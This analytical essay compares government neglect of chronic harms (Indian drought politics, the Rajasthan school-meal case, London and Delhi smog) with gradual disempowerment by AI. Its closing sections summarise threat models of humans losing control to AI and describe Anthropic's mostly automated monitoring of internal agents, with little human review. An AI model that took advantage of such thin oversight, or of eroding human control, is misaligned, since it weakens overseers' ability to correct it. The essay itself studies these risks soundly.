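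The last column of the table shows that relief doesn't depend only on television coverage. Droughts received American relief more often than earthquakes or volcanoes did, although the networks rarely covered them. The average drought affected 5.7 million people and the average earthquake 173,000, so officials could apparently recognise great need without seeing it on the news. The recipients were foreigners, who can't vote in American elections, so these decisions may have depended more on officials' judgement than decisions about domestic relief would.

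A government can also hide a harm that would otherwise be visible. According to the World Peace Foundation, authorities try to block or manipulate famine early-warning systems almost everywhere these systems operate. The authorities would have little reason to do this if they thought nobody would act on the numbers.

### Votes lost to the weather

Even when voters notice a harm, the government loses votes only if they blame it for the harm. Cole, Healy and Werker studied this using more than 21,000 contests in Indian state elections between 1977 and 1999. They compared the results with how far the previous summer's rain had been from the ideal amount for crops, which is somewhat more than a district's average.

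Rainfall one standard deviation further from the ideal reduced the value of a district's crops by 5.4 per cent and the ruling party's share of the vote by 3.25 percentage points. A quarter of the contests were won by 5.26 points or less, so a party could lose many seats after a bad monsoon.

After a drought, sitting politicians from the ruling coalition lost more than 2 points, while those from the opposition gained about 2. Neither group had caused the drought, so voters seem to have been judging the state government, which was responsible for relief.

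Voters who punish politicians for bad weather may be acting rationally. A labourer whose income has fallen can't easily tell how much of the loss is due to the rain and how much to officials who failed to help, so it is reasonable for her to think a little worse of the government, even though this will sometimes be unfair. Cole and colleagues set out several models of this kind and conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the voters were being rational.

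Governments raised relief spending by roughly a fifth for each standard deviation that the weather worsened. Voters rewarded this only slightly. A government that made the average response won back about half a percentage point, or about a seventh of what it had lost because of the weather. One that responded twice as strongly would have won back about a quarter of the loss.

Relief was cheap enough that many politicians would gladly increase it to gain even half a percentage point. States spent about 10 rupees per person on it in an average year, so the usual increase was about 2 rupees, or a few American cents. The estimated gain may be too high, because governments that send more relief may also be better at other things. Cole and colleagues had relief figures only for whole states, so they couldn't check whether the money reached the districts where votes changed.

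Voters also had short memories. Bad rain in the year before an election hurt the ruling party, but bad rain two, three or four years before had no effect. Relief given two years before an election won no votes either. Governments seemed to respond more strongly in election years, perhaps because they had noticed this, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Voters' short memories don't by themselves explain why governments neglect steady harms. Suppose that a drought costs families 10 per cent of their income in one year of a five-year term, and a steady harm costs them 2 per cent every year. If voters count only the last year, the drought has a one in five chance of falling in that year. On average, the government then faces blame for a 2 per cent loss at each election, the same as for the steady harm.

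If the steady harm loses a government fewer votes, there must be another reason as well. Voters may overlook a loss of 2 per cent because it is small, or they may have got used to it. Cole and colleagues can't test either possibility, because they measured rain against what was normal for each district. Their results show that voters punish a government for an unusually dry year, but not whether people in a district that is always poor punish it for their poverty.

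Another explanation is that steady harms reveal less about a government's ability. *Democracy and Visibility* (Mani and Mukand, 2000) defines an outcome as less visible when it is harder to judge a government's ability from it. By this definition, a harm can be widely known and still have low visibility. For example, a village could measure every child and publish the results, but the children might be short because of infections, their mothers' health or what their parents could afford. Voters would know how bad the stunting was but could not tell from it how competent their minister was.

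*Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (Mani and Mukand, 2007) helps explain why governments neglect essential public services even when the benefits are large. A politician who wants to prove his ability will put money where success is easiest to attribute to him. Better statistics on stunting might therefore do less than their supporters hope, unless they also show what the government did or failed to do.

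### Whether speed matters in itself

Besley and Burgess's model doesn't consider how suddenly a harm arrives. If 40 per cent of vulnerable people are in need, the incumbent makes the same effort whether they fell into need last month or decades ago. Besley and Burgess note that their results for ordinary years would fit a group that is permanently in need. So if the model is roughly right and governments still neglect steady harms, the reason must be that the victims can't see what the government does for them, that the media don't report it, or that the victims' votes count for less.

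Famine is more sudden than stunting but slower than an earthquake. Andrew Natsios, who ran the American government's aid agency, described it as one of the most common "slow-onset disasters". The drought in Maharashtra lasted three years. If speed mattered a great deal in itself, governments would probably find famine fairly easy to ignore.

Whether a government responds to a harm can depend on voters' reason and ability to punish it for failing to act, as well as on how sudden the harm is. The famine in southern Sudan killed people quickly, but the elected government had little to fear from the victims and did not save them. In Brazil, access to doctors had long been limited, yet health spending rose within one term once poor people's votes counted.

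These are only two cases, and they differ in much besides speed. To isolate the effect of speed, we would need to compare harms that are equally visible and equally easy to blame on someone. Suppose a government doubles the price of rice in its ration shops, either overnight or in small steps over four years. In both cases, everyone can read the price on the shop wall and knows who set it. If voters punished the overnight increase much more for the same total loss, speed would matter for its own sake. None of these researchers made such a comparison.

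Speed would probably have some effect even then. People judge their situation partly by what they are used to, and after four years of small price increases a family may have forgotten what rice once cost. A sudden loss also affects many people at once, which gives them a reason to complain together. The relief workers in Maharashtra were able to strike partly because the drought had brought them into the same programme.

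How long a harm lasts also affects how governments respond, separately from how fast it arrives. Taxpayers have more reason to object to the permanent cost of clinics and clean water than to the temporary cost of drought relief, and they would even if the need for clinics had appeared overnight.

Speed seems to matter mainly because it makes a harm easier to notice and to blame on someone. Voters may therefore start to punish politicians for a slow harm, even if it never speeds up, once they can see it and know who could have prevented it. This may sometimes follow a focusing event, a sudden disaster that draws attention to a long-standing problem.

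## How some chronic harms became political crises

Governments sometimes act on a harm they have tolerated for generations. Londoners had breathed coal smoke for centuries before Parliament restricted it in 1956, and Indian children had no enforceable right to a school lunch until 2001. Both changes followed a burst of bad publicity. But most bad publicity doesn't lead to government action, so something else must have helped in these two cases.

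### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a book about how problems reach the American government's agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his theory that policymaking has three separate "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals. The politics stream contains elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. A new policy becomes likely when somebody joins all three, but the opportunity to do so, which Kingdon called a window, is usually short. Bad statistics often aren't enough to open a window, and Kingdon thought problems needed "a little push", such as a disaster.

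Thomas Birkland later made the idea more precise by defining a "potential focusing event". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an event that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of harm to come. It affects a particular place or community, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as policymakers. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019, conference draft) repeats Kingdon's example of plane crashes. Flying is safer than driving, but a crash kills many people in one place at one time, while road deaths are scattered. Famine differs from chronic hunger in much the same way.

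Kingdon also said that an event needs an "accompaniment", meaning ideas that people were already discussing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, which gave the authorities more power to investigate and prosecute terrorism. According to Birkland, many or most of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. Congress adopted them well before the official commission on the attacks finished its investigation in 2004.

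Birkland used to think that focusing events helped governments learn what had gone wrong. He now considers this incomplete at best, because each group will interpret an event to suit the proposal it already has. So it matters who is organised when the event happens. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil on the Alaskan coast in 1989, environmental groups pressed their case in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 ended a long deadlock. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was more ambiguous, because it killed nobody and did no visible damage. The industry argued that it proved the safety systems worked. Birkland cites research showing that nuclear power had lost its political support by 1974, five years before the accident that many people believe ended the construction of new nuclear plants in America.

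### How often nothing changes

Disasters don't generally seem to make governments better at preparing for the next one. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the disasters that struck 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in their policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual made no more progress than the others, and perhaps slightly less. Of two countries with unusually large losses, Japan reported no overall change after the 2011 tsunami, while Chile reported one of the biggest improvements.

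The weakness of this study is that governments scored their own progress, on a scale from 1 to 5. An average of such scores can also miss an important reform, such as the new nuclear regulator Japan created in 2012 in response to Fukushima. The study is still good evidence that a severe disaster isn't sufficient for reform.

American mass shootings show that an event can draw attention without producing the remedy most people associate with it. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found that one mass shooting led to 15 per cent more firearm bills in the same state over the following year. This is a large response to a small share of the problem. In slides with the same title, they count 940 deaths in public mass shootings between 1989 and 2014, out of 856,897 firearm deaths. But they found no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened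 restrictions, and where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions doubled.

These legislators already believed that more people should be able to carry guns, so they had a remedy ready. Their opponents often had less to propose. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected this to change, because gun control campaigners had become better organised and could now promote specific policies whenever a shooting made the news.

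### Rajasthan's full grain stores

In 2001 the Indian state of Rajasthan had its third year of drought in a row, and newspapers reported deaths from starvation. India's government held more than 50 million tonnes of grain at the time, because it had bought grain from farmers at guaranteed prices and then couldn't sell or distribute enough of it. *Engaging people in right to food and work litigation* (Choudhury, 2002) contrasts these stocks with the 244 million rural Indians whom official estimates had put below the poverty line in 1993–94.

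Hunger alone had drawn little press attention. *Democracy and Right to Food* (Drèze 2004) cites a count of the 300 opinion articles that *The Hindu*, one of India's best newspapers, published in the first half of 2000, none of which was about health or nutrition. The full grain stores gave journalists something new to write about and took away the government's best excuse, that it had no food.

In April 2001 the People's Union for Civil Liberties asked India's Supreme Court to make the government act. Most of the lawyers expected to lose, according to *Rights-based Approach to Development* (Guha-Khasnobis and Vivek, 2007), which was co-written by a member of the group that guided the case. Indian law had no explicit, enforceable right to food, so the lawyers had to rely on the right to life. To their surprise, the court accepted the petition and extended it to the whole country.

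The government said in its defence that it already had eight schemes for feeding and supporting the poor. The petitioners replied that these were inadequate and that officials weren't fully carrying them out. On 28 November 2001 the court ordered the government to carry out the schemes. The order entitled every child in a state-supported primary school to a cooked meal on at least 200 days a year, and the poorest families to heavily subsidised grain. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream needed very little work, because the government had already designed the schemes that the court ordered it to carry out.

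Most states tried to avoid complying. Three already served cooked meals to all primary pupils, but of the others only Rajasthan met the deadline in early 2002. The rest said that they had no money, that children might get food poisoning, or that a midday meal was not part of local eating habits. India Together quoted the judges as observing that politicians never told the public they couldn't provide basic amenities, but always pleaded poverty in their statements to the court. No politician wanted to campaign against school lunches, but he could quietly fail to provide them, and an elected government can neglect a chronic harm in this way.

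Campaigners made it harder for states to ignore the court's orders. The court appointed two commissioners to monitor compliance, and local groups told them which states were failing to comply. Researchers surveyed three states that had started serving school meals and found that schools could serve them safely if they met basic standards. Campaigners also held public hearings, described in Frontline's *Food for all*, where villagers could compare official spending records with what they had received. By January 2005 nearly every state was providing the meals.

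### Judges or voters?

The courts and campaigners deserve most of the credit for the timing. The national school meal scheme dated from 1995, but most states were still not providing cooked meals several elections later. In Seminar's *Food from the courts*, Harsh Mander concedes that there is a persuasive argument against leaving such rights to judges, since governments already answer to voters. He still thinks only the law can make states raise enough money to keep everyone alive, and the states' behaviour between 2001 and 2004 supports his view.

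Elections mattered too. Tamil Nadu had introduced school meals for most children in 1982, under a popular chief minister and without any court order. In 2004 Indian voters replaced the national government with a coalition that had promised meals in every primary school. It brought in a tax for education and used some of the money to pay one rupee per child per day towards cooking, which made it much easier for reluctant states to continue the meals the court had got them to start. It also introduced a law guaranteeing rural employment, which the campaigners had been planning to ask the court for.

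Politicians can't count on voters to reward them for food programs. In 2013 the same coalition passed the National Food Security Act, which entitled about two-thirds of Indians to cheap grain, normally 5 kilograms per person a month. It then lost the 2014 election badly. Rajasthan's government, which had been prompt with school meals, had also lost its next election, in December 2003. Neither government necessarily lost because of its food policy, and in Chhattisgarh a government that greatly improved the ration shops won re-election twice.

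Governments may have more to fear from taking food away. The party that won in 2014 kept the Act, and in 2023 it made the grain free. A legal ration changes the kind of harm a government would cause by neglect. If officials suddenly stop a ration that a family collects every month, the family knows exactly what it has lost and whom to blame, whereas the hunger of a family that has never had cheap grain has no obvious date or culprit.

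### What happened to nutrition

The orders got food to children much faster than they improved nutrition. *Enforcing the Right to Food in India* (Cheriyan 2006) describes new reports of hunger deaths in 2004 and 2005 in Baran district in Rajasthan, the state where the case began.

Nationally, the share of young children who were underweight kept falling at about the same slow pace as before. Drèze puts it at 53 per cent in 1992–93 and 47 per cent in 1998–99, a fall of about one percentage point a year. Later surveys in the same series, which used a different growth standard, found a fall from about 43 per cent in 2005–06 to 32 per cent in 2019–21, or roughly three-quarters of a point a year. There is no sign of a sudden improvement after the court's orders, though we can't know what would have happened without them.

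School meals were unlikely to change these figures much in the short term. The surveys measure children under five, and in the earlier rounds only those under three or four, while the meals begin at about six, after most of the damage from stunting has happened. Cheap grain doesn't clean drinking water or prevent diarrhoea either. But the meals may benefit the next generation. In 2021 Suman Chakrabarti and colleagues found that women who had been eligible for school meals as girls had taller children, even after allowing for many other differences. If that result is right, part of the 2001 order's success won't appear in the statistics until the 2020s or later.

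The campaign therefore did well at relieving hunger but less well at removing the causes of undernutrition. It won what a judge can easily order and check, such as a hot lunch. The court also ordered a childcare centre in every settlement, which was closer to what babies needed, but building a centre is much easier than making sure its staff can help a sick or badly fed infant.

### London, December 1952

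On 5 December 1952, cold, still air trapped the smoke from London's coal fires and power stations close to the ground. The fog lasted until 9 December. Londoners were used to fog, and few realised at first that this one was killing people on a large scale. The clearest evidence came from registered deaths, which in Greater London rose from 2,062 in the week ending 6 December to 4,703 in the following week.

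The first official estimate for the London smog of December 1952 was about 4,000 excess deaths. Deaths remained high well into 1953, and the government attributed this to influenza. In 2001 Michelle Bell and Devra Davis argued that influenza could explain only a small part of the increase and put the total at about 12,000. Coal smoke had been shortening lives in London every winter, but this time officials could link the deaths to a specific event and estimate how many there were.

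Ministers still didn't want to act. Britain was short of money and smokeless fuel, and people were fond of their open fires. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, told Parliament he saw no need for further general legislation. In private he wrote that "we cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy". One early measure let doctors prescribe masks to people with heart and lung disease.

In July 1953 the government appointed a committee under Sir Hugh Beaver, an engineer and industrialist. The government may have hoped that the issue would fade, but in 1954 the committee recommended a law to cut smoke from homes as well as factories. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative MP, then introduced his own bill, which he withdrew after the government promised to introduce one. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in July 1956. It let local councils ban smoke in designated areas, where most householders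 could get public funds for 70 per cent of the cost of converting their fireplaces.

This remedy predated Beaver's committee. The National Smoke Abatement Society and its predecessors had campaigned against coal smoke since the nineteenth century, and Manchester and Coventry had already set up small smokeless zones. The smog made the campaigners' proposal urgent. London had had deadly smogs before, including in 1880 and 1891, but there were then far fewer alternatives to coal that a government could have told people to burn.

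Voters' role in this is harder to determine. The Conservatives won the general election of May 1955 with a larger majority, more than a year before the Act passed, so voters didn't punish them for the smog. But Macmillan's remark suggests that he was worried about public opinion, and ministers may have promised a law partly to keep the issue from hurting them. If so, the threat of losing votes held them accountable even though they stayed in office.

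Unlike most responses to disasters, the Clean Air Act dealt with a cause of the harm. It took effect slowly, and another smog killed several hundred Londoners in December 1962. Smoke levels fell substantially over the next two decades, though not solely because of the Act. Smoke had already begun to decline before 1956, and households were also switching to gas and electricity for convenience.

### Delhi's yearly smog

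Delhi has a peak like London's every year. From about October to January, cool, still air traps fumes from traffic, industry and domestic fires. For a few of those weeks, farmers in Punjab and Haryana add smoke by burning the stubble left after the rice harvest. Over the year, the most dangerous fine particles average around 100 micrograms per cubic metre, about 20 times the WHO's guideline. Everyone can see the smog, and newspapers print the readings daily.

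It is hard to find an election that air pollution has clearly decided. In November 2019 an official panel declared a public health emergency in Delhi, and the state government, run by the Aam Aadmi Party, gave masks to schoolchildren. Three months later the party won 62 of the 70 seats in the state assembly.

AAP lost power in February 2025, after another winter of very bad air. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which also governs India, won 48 seats to AAP's 22. Pollution may have contributed, and because the parties' vote shares differed by only about two percentage points, even a small effect could have mattered. But the air had been about as dirty before AAP's landslide in 2020. Other things had changed more since then. For example, AAP's leader, Arvind Kejriwal, had spent several months in jail on corruption charges.

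The BJP then had to deal with the smog itself. In November 2025 residents protested at India Gate in central Delhi, and police detained some of them. At the end of that month the city held by-elections in 12 of its 250 municipal wards. The BJP won seven, down from nine. This is the most recent result that bears on the question, but it is very weak evidence, because turnout was low and two wards could change hands for purely local reasons. Delhi isn't due to elect a new assembly until 2030.

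The five conditions for a punishable harm help to explain why Delhi's smog has had less effect than London's.

| Condition | Rajasthan, 2001 | London, 1952 | Delhi, each winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear onset | For the drought, but not for the chronic hunger | Yes | Yes, but it happens every year |
| Visible harm | Yes, beside full grain stores | Yes, once registrars had counted the deaths | The smog is, but the deaths mostly aren't |
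| Responsible government | Clearer after the court's order | Yes | Divided among several |
| Known remedy | Yes, eight existing schemes | Yes, smokeless fuel | Partly, but slow and costly |
| Victims' votes matter | Yes, though weakly | Yes | Yes, but so do the polluters' |

The biggest difference between Delhi and London is probably responsibility. Much of Delhi's pollution comes from outside the city, and for years the BJP and AAP ran different governments in the region and blamed each other. When AAP governed Delhi and the Congress party governed Punjab, AAP could complain about Punjab's farmers. This became awkward after AAP won Punjab in 2022, and now the BJP governs Delhi and can complain about AAP in Punjab. A Delhi resident can't vote in Punjab, and no party there wants to upset farmers by stopping them from burning stubble. In London, the people who lit the coal fires were largely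 the ones who breathed the smoke, and the state paid most of the cost of replacing their grates.

Delhi's smog also fails one part of Birkland's definition because it isn't rare. The first severe smog might shock people, but by the tenth they have bought air purifiers or got used to coughing. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated events can open a window for policy change where a single event would not. Regular smog could in principle build up pressure in this way, but so far people seem mostly to have settled into a routine.

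This routine has been in place since 2017. As the air quality index rises past 200, 300, 400 and 450, officials impose stricter measures, and at the highest stage they may keep most trucks out of the city, stop construction and move school classes online. They lift the restrictions when the wind improves. These measures may lower the peak somewhat, but few of them reduce pollution for long. The Supreme Court took the most impressive action against a cause of the pollution in 1998, when it ordered the city's buses to switch from diesel to compressed natural gas. The buses had switched by the end of 2002, but growing traffic and other sources later outweighed much of the gain.

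### Making an event out of a number

Some harms never reach a visible peak, but someone can still give them a date by measuring them and announcing that they have crossed a threshold. This is one purpose of the IPC's famine classification. Hunger in a district may have been getting worse for a year before a famine declaration makes it news.

DeLeo and colleagues describe something similar in the Covid-19 pandemic. In their view, case numbers rose so fast that people came to see the pandemic as a single event, though it lacked the suddenness and single location of a classic focusing event. People paid most attention to milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death. Congress passed 11 laws in response between March and the end of September 2020. Almost all relieved the immediate effects and none aimed to prevent another pandemic, so milestones can lead politicians to spend heavily without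 addressing the cause.

Forecasters warned of disaster in Somalia for months, but donors responded on a large scale only after the UN declared famine in July 2011. A later study estimated that about 258,000 people died between October 2010 and April 2012, roughly half of them before the declaration.

A threshold also makes conditions just below it look acceptable. Suppose a camp of 100,000 people has 2.1 deaths per 10,000 a day, and a province of 2 million has 1.9. If both meet the other two tests, only the camp can be classified as in Famine, even though 21 people are dying each day in the camp and 380 in the province. A donor who waits for a Famine classification will send help to the camp, where fewer people are dying.

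Places that narrowly miss the famine threshold have probably lost attention as a result, though it is hard to measure how much. In 2022 Somalia came close to famine again. No area crossed the threshold, but researchers later estimated 43,000 excess deaths that year. Donors increased their aid after the IPC projected a famine, so a forecast can prompt some of the response that a declaration would. But aid agencies complained throughout the year that the money was arriving too slowly and that people would die before a famine was declared.

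Thresholds like these measure how badly the victims are doing, but the Indian court set one that measured what the government did. A state had to serve a cooked meal on 200 days a year, and if it served none, the violation was obvious. Nobody had to prove that missing lunch had stunted a particular child's growth. Such a rule makes it much easier to blame a government for a slow harm, but it works only if somebody already knows what the government should be doing. Officials may also be tempted to satisfy the rule and forget its purpose, for example by serving very poor meals on all 200 days.

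## The view that gradual AI disempowerment is a chronic harm

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose influence over their own economy and government as AI systems take over their work, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Governments would find this loss easy to neglect, for many of the same reasons they neglect chronic hunger, and delay might be more dangerous than it is with hunger. Campaigners in India could ask a court for school lunches because everyone knew what a hungry child needed, but it is harder to say what a court should order if people are slowly losing influence.

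### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and boycott companies, but more because institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they need most people to obey the law voluntarily. Even a dictator has to consider whether his troops would refuse an order.

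AI could replace people in all these roles. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator could do arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know what to calculate. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, displaced workers may have no other work to move to. They would then have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what they want. A government could tax the profits of AI businesses instead of wages, and rely on automated surveillance and weapons instead of police officers and soldiers.

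Each replacement could be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that keeps people in charge of buying supplies may lose business to a competitor whose software does it faster. A ministry may find that AI makes fewer mistakes than its officials and takes no bribes. A lonely person may find an AI companion more patient than his friends. Nobody in these examples wants humanity to lose influence, and any company or country that held back alone might fall behind.

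Over time, people would have less say in what the economy produces. They would also have less control over how their culture changes, because AI systems would write and recommend more of what they read. Elections would continue but have less effect on what governments do, and politicians might rely on AI to draft legislation and even to tell them what the existing law is.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losing human influence over the economy could weaken human influence over government, and vice versa, even though we might expect a healthy one to correct the other. Companies can use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a well-meant correction can backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people stay fed, but they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them for revenue.

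Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and don't estimate how likely the outcome is. Their argument relies heavily on AI replacing people almost everywhere, because workers who remained essential in even a few industries could strike. It also assumes that people wouldn't resist effectively, an assumption that Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, considers implausible.

### Catastrophes that build up

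*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) had already distinguished two ways AI could cause a catastrophe that humanity never recovers from. A decisive catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system using up the world's resources in pursuit of a trivial goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

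She illustrates the second with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos and propaganda have destroyed public trust, and criminals can break into almost any household device. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow the blackouts, and governments that are struggling at home can't cooperate to prevent wars.

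The accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes would be easier for voters to notice than gradual disempowerment. Some of the smaller harms that lead to it might be acute. A large cyberattack, for example, has a date and victims, and voters could punish a government for failing to prevent it. The final collapse would also be obvious, though by then no new government could repair the damage. Gradual disempowerment needn't include any such event, so it is closer to chronic hunger. Kasirzadeh's scenario is more like a country that chronic hunger has left too weak to survive a bad harvest.

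Several authors have compared the gradual effects of AI with other slow changes. Kasirzadeh mentions greenhouse gases, because each emission does little harm by itself. *Artificial intelligence and its ‘slow violence’ to human rights* (Teo, 2025) borrows its term for gradual, grinding harm from writers on environmental justice. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy had all the land and political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

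*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closest to Sen, arguing that institutions attend to visible crises and neglect structural risks that nobody can see. But none of these authors has compared gradual disempowerment with famine and chronic hunger, and apparently nobody else has either. The comparison applies Sen's argument to a problem he wasn't writing about, and no one has tested it.

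### The five conditions

Gradual disempowerment looks much like child stunting on the five conditions for a punishable harm. It has no clear onset, because people could lose influence through many small changes without any sudden advance in AI. A newspaper could report that a benefits office had automated its appeals, but nobody could identify the week when people lost control of the state.

Voters would notice some of the effects, such as lost jobs. The loss of influence would be much harder to see, because there would still be elections, ministers and a parliament. Kulveit and colleagues admit that even researchers would struggle to measure this loss, since we often have nothing outside an institution to compare it with. A nurse can compare a stunted child with the WHO's growth standards, but there is no such standard for how much influence a citizen should have.

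It would also be hard to say who was responsible. AI developers would have built the systems, employers and ministries would have bought them, and customers would have chosen the cheaper service. Even in Delhi, where only a few governments share responsibility for the smog, each has blamed the others. A minister accused of giving too much control to AI could also reply, with some justification, that other countries would have gone ahead anyway.

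Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring people to oversee critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and taxing the revenue that AI generates, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The rules would give up some of AI's benefits, so companies would have a reason to evade them, and a country that adopted them alone might become poorer than its rivals. India's Supreme Court could order the government to carry out eight existing schemes, but a court asked to stop gradual disempowerment would have nothing comparable to enforce.

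Only the condition about votes seems to hold, since almost all voters would be victims. In Plümper and Neumayer's theory, governments are most likely to abandon small groups, so a harm to nearly everyone should be harder to ignore. But the harm may not reach everyone at once. If translators lose their bargaining power years before plumbers do, the people already affected could be a minority at every election until late in the process. Many of them would also benefit from AI as customers and might not want the government to restrict it.

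### Growing richer while losing influence

Stunted children get nothing in return for their lost height, but people who lose influence to AI may become richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", in which the economy grows quickly, public services improve and crime falls while people's share of economic power shrinks. In a simple model they include, wages rise for a time before collapsing.

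Gradual disempowerment could be even harder for voters to punish than chronic hunger if their incomes rise while they lose influence. Cole and colleagues found that Indian voters turned against ruling parties when bad weather reduced the value of their crops. If voters also reward governments when incomes rise, a government could win elections because of the same changes that were reducing voters' influence.

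Gradual disempowerment would be much harder to welcome than the English aristocracy's loss of power if it left power with AI systems that didn't care what people wanted, or with the handful of people who controlled them. Some people may doubt that it is a harm at all, because few now regret that the aristocracy lost power, and many aristocrats continued to live comfortably. But the aristocracy's power went to other people, who had at least as good a claim to it.

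The new prosperity might not last, either. If AI made most work worthless, people without savings or shares would be as vulnerable as Sen's landless labourers, and would depend on whatever the state chose to give them. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities, even in a very rich economy. This would be a failure of entitlement, like the Bangladesh famine of 1974.

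### A state that needs its citizens less

Chronic hunger doesn't take away anyone's vote. The vote of a labourer who was badly fed as a child counts as much as a minister's, and a party may decide at any election that it needs his support. When a coalition promised Indian children school meals in 2004, their parents' votes still counted as much as they ever had.

People who lost influence to AI might keep the legal right to vote too, but election results would be harder to enforce. A government that loses an election has to leave partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers might stop cooperating if it stayed. If machines did most of their work, a government could ignore the voters more easily. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government could use AI to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

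The main evidence offered for this view is the "rentier state", a country whose government lives largely on income such as oil revenue and so needs taxpayers less. The record of these countries is mixed. Ross found that Oman and Saudi Arabia reduced child mortality impressively, so a government may look after people whose taxes it doesn't need. But their citizens couldn't vote out a ruler who stopped doing so. Norway also has large oil revenues, but it was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

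Norway's experience with oil suggests that strong democratic institutions can survive when a government depends less on its taxpayers. But oil replaces only tax revenue. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, staff its army and do most of its work, and AI might eventually replace them in those roles too. No existing country is a good test of what would happen then.

### Why delay could make correction harder

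If a government needs its citizens less and less, its reasons to help them may weaken every year it waits. The formula derived earlier from Besley and Burgess's model gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. An opportunistic politician's effort is proportional to the square of what he gains from re-election, so if the gain halves, his effort falls to a quarter.

His gain could fall because holding office gives him less power as automated agencies and AI companies make more of the important decisions. It could also fall because he expects to keep much of his power even if he loses. Suppose it falls by 10 per cent a year. The last column of the table shows how much media coverage of his efforts would have to increase to keep him working as hard as he does today.

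| Years of delay | Gain from re-election | Effort | Media coverage needed to offset the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Today's level |
| 3 | 73% | 53% | 1.4 times as much |
| 5 | 59% | 35% | 1.7 times as much |
| 10 | 35% | 12% | 2.9 times as much |

If a remedy needed at least half of today's effort, the politician would still be willing to make that effort after three years, but not after four. With chronic hunger, his gain from re-election doesn't fall just because the hunger continues. Ten years of delay would harm a great many children, but he would have as much reason to help at the end as at the beginning.

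The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the power of 2 depends on the assumption that the share of voters who find out what a politician has done rises with the square root of the politician's effort. If the share rises with the cube root, the power is 1.5, and effort would fall to 21 per cent of its starting level after ten years instead of 12 per cent. Effort falls faster than the gain from re-election under either assumption.

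The table also suggests that the politician would keep working just as hard if media coverage grew by about 11 per cent a year, because effort depends as strongly on coverage as on the gain from re-election. Delay is therefore most dangerous when power moves away from elected politicians faster than voters learn what those politicians are doing about it.

The formula probably understates the problem in one respect, because it includes only what politicians do for votes. A government that needs healthy workers and loyal soldiers has reasons to look after people even when no election is near, and those reasons would weaken too.

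Sahoo suggests that governments could also become less able to act. Each visible crisis takes money and skilled analysts away from prevention, until the government no longer employs anyone who can challenge an AI system's recommendations. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. The mechanism is plausible, since relief work competes with prevention for staff. But the time estimates come from a model of a hypothetical future, so they are very weak evidence of how long a real government would have.

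### What the 2026 measurements show

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. It isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

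Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so the company was using its own product to judge that product. The rise since February may also look more abrupt than it was. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have raised a large share of them to that level.

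Anthropic's figures on supervision may be better evidence of who is in control. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to people. So software does nearly all of this checking, even at a company that publicly worries about losing control of AI. Human review of computer code has also become a bottleneck there, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That gives the company an obvious reason to let people review less.

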